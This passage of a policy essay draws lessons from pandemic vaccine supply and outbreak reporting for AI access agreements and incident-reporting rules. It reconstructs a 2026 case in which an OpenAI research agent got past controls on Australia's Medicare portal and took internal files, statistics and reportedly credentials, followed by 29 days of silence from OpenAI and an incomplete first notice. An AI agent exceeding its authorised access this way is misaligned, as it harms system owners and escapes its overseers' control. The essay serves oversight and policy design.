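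| Prepaid capacity in the user's country | A home factory with the recipe and the right to keep its output | A data centre the user paid for and runs itself | Only new chips and repairs; everything, if a foreign company runs it |
| Prepaid capacity abroad | Serum Institute output that CEPI helped to fund | Reserved time in an American data centre | Yes, at once |
| Enforceable contract | The EU's contract with AstraZeneca | A signed agreement with a developer to provide a model | Yes; a court may award money later, unless a government order excuses the supplier |
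| Goodwill | Moderna's patent pledge; the WHO technology pool | "Trusted partner" status; early testing by Britain's institute | Yes, with a phone call |

During the pandemic, only stock the user already held was safe from the host state. The equivalent for AI is holding a copy of the model, which is hardest to arrange for the best models. No frontier developer is likely to hand over its strongest model's weights, and its government would probably forbid it. Open models can be stored anywhere, but they trail the strongest closed ones by some months. That lag is a serious handicap in finding flaws before an attacker with a better model does, but less of one in searching logs for traces of an intrusion.

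Contracts are a little more useful than the table suggests. They hold up well when a supplier has a commercial incentive to break them, such as a higher offer from a richer customer, and much of the vaccine shortage came from such incentives. They don't hold up against a government order, which is why paying customers lost Fable 5 on 12 June along with everyone else. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A duty office with staff of several nationalities should consider this before an emergency.

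Mutual dependence can also back a promise in a way that no contract does. In early 2021 the EU considered stopping vaccine exports to Britain, but a British supplier made the lipids that the Pfizer vaccine needed, so both sides would have lost. The EU held back. Bown proposes a treaty to secure this kind of restraint. Governments would jointly fund production and agree on shares in advance, and any that blocked exports would face trade penalties from the others. In AI, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have some leverage of this sort, since American companies depend on their chipmaking machines, factories and memory chips. Most countries have none, but they could gain some by joining a purchasing group that includes one of the three.

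### What to write into the draft

- *A reserve for the first three weeks.* Each member, or a few neighbours together, keeps open models and enough chips to search its most important systems. Two hundred chips at an assumed $40,000 each, installed, would cost $8 million. The June cut-off lasted 18 days, so three weeks would have covered it.
- *A share instead of a fixed amount.* A supplier that owes 1,000 chips and has none to spare will default on all of them. One that owes 5% of whatever it is running can still deliver in a shortage, and it delivers as it goes instead of after its other customers, as drug companies are to do under the Pandemic Agreement.
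- *The host government's signature.* It issues a licence in advance for named duty offices and named defensive uses. It may suspend the licence for a security reason, but must give the reason in writing, and the suspension ends after 14 days unless renewed.
- *Limits that follow the risk.* If a model's safeguards have failed, the host may restrict the model for everyone, including its own users. It may not restore access to its own hospitals and leave out a partner's hospitals that meet the same conditions.
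- *Two host states.* No member relies on one country for more than half of its emergency supply. COVAX planned to get most of its early doses from one.
- *Published terms.* Suppliers disclose quantities, delivery dates and places in the queue, without prices if necessary.

The host government's signature will be the hardest to get. The United States has little reason to limit its own discretion, and after June it can say that it had a real security concern and resolved it in under three weeks. It might accept a narrower promise to keep one defensive model available to partners' duty offices while it reviews the others. COVAX's forecasts did harm partly because governments believed them, so if the United States refuses even the narrower promise, the draft should call the access voluntary to keep health ministries from relying on it.

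Some signs that a promise of access is failing appear before a crisis. Suppliers stop giving delivery dates and offer "priority" instead, or a renewed contract adds the words "subject to export law". Foreign customers wait longer than domestic ones for the same service. The clearest sign is that a partner government quietly buys its own supply while still praising the shared pool, as most rich members of COVAX did in 2020. A yearly drill would show more than any of these signs. A duty office would request its promised access without warning and record how many hours pass before it can use it.

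## Try the arrangement on a real case: OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal

The Medicare breach is a better test of a draft arrangement than a drill, because OpenAI and the Australian government did not know in the summer of 2026 that anyone would time their response. It is also unusually well documented. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Unless another source is cited, the dates here come from Information Age's reconstruction and are in Australian Eastern time.

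### From the portal to the prime minister

Early on Friday 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was looking for figures on medical spending. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports and OpenAI's own account, says the task was to find spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. After failing to get the figure from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent found a way through the public interface of the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved internal files and unpublished statistics without anyone at Services Australia noticing.

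OpenAI did not notice either. It began reviewing its old training and test runs only after the Hugging Face break-in became public in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare entry by 12 August.

At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email at 2.12 pm on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. They began testing the reported flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. That day the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, according to Coker. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

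### Where the 97 days went

| What was happening | Dates | Days | Share of total | Who held things up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | 19 June – 12 August | 54 | 56% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI knew and Australia did not | 12 August – 10 September | 29 | 30% | OpenAI |
| The email lay unread | 10 – 11 September | 1 | 1% | Services Australia |
| The agency checked the flaw | 11 – 15 September | 4 | 4% | Services Australia |
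| The news travelled to the prime minister's office | 15 – 19 September | 4 | 4% | Australian government |
| The government prepared its statement | 19 – 24 September | 5 | 5% | Australian government |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days (86%) and the government for 14. This split makes the government look a little better than it should, because a reporting duty can only bind somebody who knows there is something to report. Counting from 12 August leaves 43 days, of which OpenAI took 29 (67%) and the government 14 (33%). The documents show only that OpenAI had its record by 12 August. If staff knew earlier, then for some of the 54 days before that date OpenAI knew and had not reported it.

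For those 29 days, OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government server and the server's owner did not. The direct harm seems to have been small. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. But anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it in the meantime.

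*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited because it wanted to give Australia a full account and needed time to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, explained the choice of inbox to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, saying that staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to reach "the technical counterparties" (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

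After four weeks of investigation, OpenAI's five-paragraph email of 10 September still got an important point wrong. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public account, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. A two-line warning on 13 August would have served Australia better. Kwon drew the same lesson at the hearing: "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

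Services Australia made a smaller version of the same mistake when it waited for its own team to confirm the flaw before telling the country's cyber security centre. Chinese officials gave a similar reason for holding back the coronavirus genome. Wanting to be sure is respectable, but waiting for certainty does the most harm where nobody has agreed that a first notice may be incomplete.

### The apology and Canberra's response

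In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published five days after Albanese's statement, OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. Its models had reached systems at four Australian agencies, two of them state bodies. Kwon told the committee that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in the research environments involved.

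Albanese set up a taskforce and ordered an urgent review of whether anyone committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The review will also examine why Australia's security agencies missed the intrusion, ABC News reported. Services Australia closed the portal and moved its data. National AI laws are due early in 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*.

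### The same facts under each deadline

The table treats every reporting period as starting on 12 August, when OpenAI certainly knew of the event. It gives the last day for a first notice under each rule and whether the rule would have covered the event.

| Rule | Deadline | Notice due by | Would it have applied? | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | 15 days | 27 August | No, nobody died or was injured and no catastrophic risk was apparent | California's emergency office |
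| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful, because this was an internal research run and the victim was outside the EU | EU AI Office |
| New York and Illinois laws (from 2027) | 72 hours | 15 August | Not yet in force | State authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | 72 hours | 15 August | Not yet law | US authorities |
| White House instruction (October 2026) | Immediately | 12 August | Came two months too late | US government |
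| Australia's Privacy Act (in force) | 30 days to assess a suspected breach | None for OpenAI | No, it concerns personal information and binds the body that holds it | Australia's privacy regulator |
| A 24-hour rule for unauthorised entry (proposed) | 24 hours | 13 August | Yes | Duty office in Australia |

None of the rules in force clearly required OpenAI to tell anybody in Australia. The most familiar duty, to report a breach of personal data, did not apply because no personal data was involved. Even if patient records had been stolen, that duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which did not know about the incident. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, told an online event that AI companies tend to overlook how far existing law, including cybersecurity rules, already covers them, according to White. Kind may well be right about how carefully a developer must run its tests,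 but reporting duties in such laws usually fall on whoever operates the affected system. For example, the 12-hour and 72-hour deadlines in Australia's critical-infrastructure law bind the operator.

The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines that negotiators argue over differ by two days, but the Australian government took nine days to get the news from one inbox to the prime minister's office. Who receives the report matters even more than the deadline, because an on-time report to Sacramento, Brussels or Washington would have saved Australia no time unless somebody there passed it on, and none of these rules requires them to.

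Australia could close this gap for itself in its 2027 law by requiring any developer whose agent enters an Australian system to report it to a named office. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, in Australia and elsewhere. The practical reason to agree on one form across borders is that if thirty countries each write their own, a developer will have to fill in thirty forms during a serious incident.

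### Which clause would have saved which days

The *trigger* would have saved the most time. A 24-hour rule for unauthorised entry would have cut OpenAI's 29 days of silence to one. The rule's weak point is the word "unauthorised". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived copies of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had opened it to guests, and that the site itself sent queries through a guest route, so the agent may partly have used the portal as guests were meant to. Bot Mutiny points out that this analysis came before OpenAI's fuller statement that the model ran commands and took credentials, which is much harder to call a guest visit.

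OpenAI has already relied on the ambiguity once. It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about its agents' activity only on 24 September, the day Albanese spoke, because the access "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI says that the data appeared to be public and that its agents' attempts to get past the access controls failed. But those attempts came immediately before the successful entry at Medicare. The clause should therefore require a notice whenever the developer cannot tell whether the owner allowed the access, and let the owner decide whether it was allowed.

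Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that the company would have notified Australia "within a matter of days or sooner". That would have dealt with the 29 days but not the 54, because a company can't report a breach until it finds it. Anthropic took from January to August to find one of its own.

Naming the right recipient would have shortened the nine days inside government. Services Australia already had a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the tip-off inbox depended on a daily check. OpenAI sent separate notices to Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, to a New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and to the health and welfare institute on 24 September. A single national office receiving all four would have seen that the incidents had one cause. High-level contact did not fill this gap.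 Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it then.

The arrangement should also require recipients to reply. OpenAI offered a briefing in its first email, but Services Australia did not ask the company for details until 22 September, twelve days later. Gallagher said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing that day. Requiring the duty office to reply within 24 hours would have had no downside for Australia.

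*Limits on use* would have saved no time here. The agent took program files and aggregate statistics, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't suggest that the company was worried about users' data. Such limits might help with the agent's activity logs, which are still unavailable. Bot Mutiny noted in October that neither side had released them.

The effect of *protection* is harder to judge. OpenAI said it waited in order to be thorough, but its lawyers also had reasons for caution, because a California official was answering lawmakers' questions about the Hugging Face hack two days before the company recorded the Medicare entry. The reporting inequality would have favoured silence, because Services Australia had noticed nothing in almost eight weeks and had no obvious reason to start looking.

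OpenAI reported anyway, which counts against the simplest form of the inequality. Perhaps the company expected outsiders to find the breach, since research groups were already investigating its agents, or perhaps it valued its standing with governments more than the four quantities reflect. Its report was still late and gave little detail, as the COVID-19 record would suggest for a party that gains little from being open.

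A safe harbour open only to those who report within 24 hours would have given OpenAI a reason to report sooner, because each day spent perfecting its account would have risked losing the protection. It would not have made OpenAI immune, since the possible police referral concerns the entry itself and would also have followed if a journalist had found it.

Only *other routes* could have shortened the 54 days in which nobody knew, and one of them, Hugging Face's announcement of its own break-in, did. The announcement came on 16 July, 27 days after the Medicare entry, and OpenAI had its record 27 days later. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI might not have looked. Signed agent traffic would have put OpenAI's name in the portal's logs, but somebody would have had to read them. The portal is popular with researchers, so one more automated visitor might not have stood out.

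Monitoring by the developer could save more time than all the other clauses combined. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. If so, they would cut the 54 days to hours. A drafter should ask the evaluators now working inside the company to test this claim with a staged intrusion before relying on it.

*Return* came last and did not speed anything up. After the public criticism, OpenAI offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund, along with a local taskforce. These are goodwill promises to a country where developers hope to build data centres and research laboratories. A smaller market might have received only the email, without a visit from the chief strategy officer. Under a standard contract signed beforehand, every victim would get the same help, and OpenAI would have known whom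 to contact.

If all these clauses were in place but detection were no better, OpenAI would send a first notice on 13 August, and the duty office would pass it to the responsible officials by 14 August. They would learn of the breach 56 days after the entry instead of 92. The draft therefore meets the test of warning Canberra well before 10 September. For most of those 56 days, nobody had looked at the logs.

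### Scoring the two arrangements

The same list can also be used to assess the US–China channel and Singapore's pilot. "Met" means that a government has publicly described a feature that would satisfy the item, and "not met" means that the described design leaves it out. "Unknown" means that the governments had said nothing definite on the point by late November 2026.

| Test | US–China channel | Singapore's pilot |
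|---|---|---|
| Trigger covers an intrusion without proven harm | Unknown, no threshold published | Met, serious failures without harm count |
| Deadline for a first notice | Unknown | Unknown |
| Named office, open at all hours | Unknown | Unknown |
| Limits on use of reports | Unknown | Unknown, beyond respect for security and commercial sensitivities |
| Protection for the reporting party | Unknown | Unknown |
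| Routes besides the developer and its government | Not met | Met, users of AI systems can report |
| Return for reporting | Met, each side gets the other's warnings | Unknown |
| Would have carried a warning to Canberra | Not met, Australia is not a party | Unknown, depends on who joins |

Singapore's pilot scores better partly because it is still a proposal, and a proposal can include everything. The US–China channel has the support of both presidents, which the table does not measure.

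For the US–China channel, the closest precedent is Wuhan, where the duty to notify led China to confirm an outbreak that others had already noticed, but to share few details. If OpenAI's agent had entered a statistics portal in Beijing instead, and OpenAI and Washington had each moved as fast as OpenAI and Canberra did, China would have heard 38 days after OpenAI knew, and only if Washington chose to pass the news on. More probably, Chinese engineers would notice something first and Beijing would use the channel to ask about it, so drafters should not expect governments to report incidents unprompted.

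GISAID is the better guide to Singapore's pilot. Many laboratories used it when its terms benefited them, but many of their sequences came weeks or months late, even from wealthy countries. The pilot will probably collect many reports of failures that users can see, with long and uneven delays, mostly from countries that can spare the staff. It would have contained no report of the Medicare incident before 10 September, because the victim had not noticed it.

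The pilot could have been useful after that date. An outsider recognised Omicron because sequences from several countries were in one database. Storing notices from the four Australian agencies with reports from Hugging Face and other victims might likewise have shown how widely one company's agents had intruded. Participation is voluntary, so members could quickly leave if a government used one of the first reports against its sender. If a frontier developer uses the pilot in its first year to report an intrusion that no victim has noticed, the pilot will have done better than the COVID-19 record suggests.
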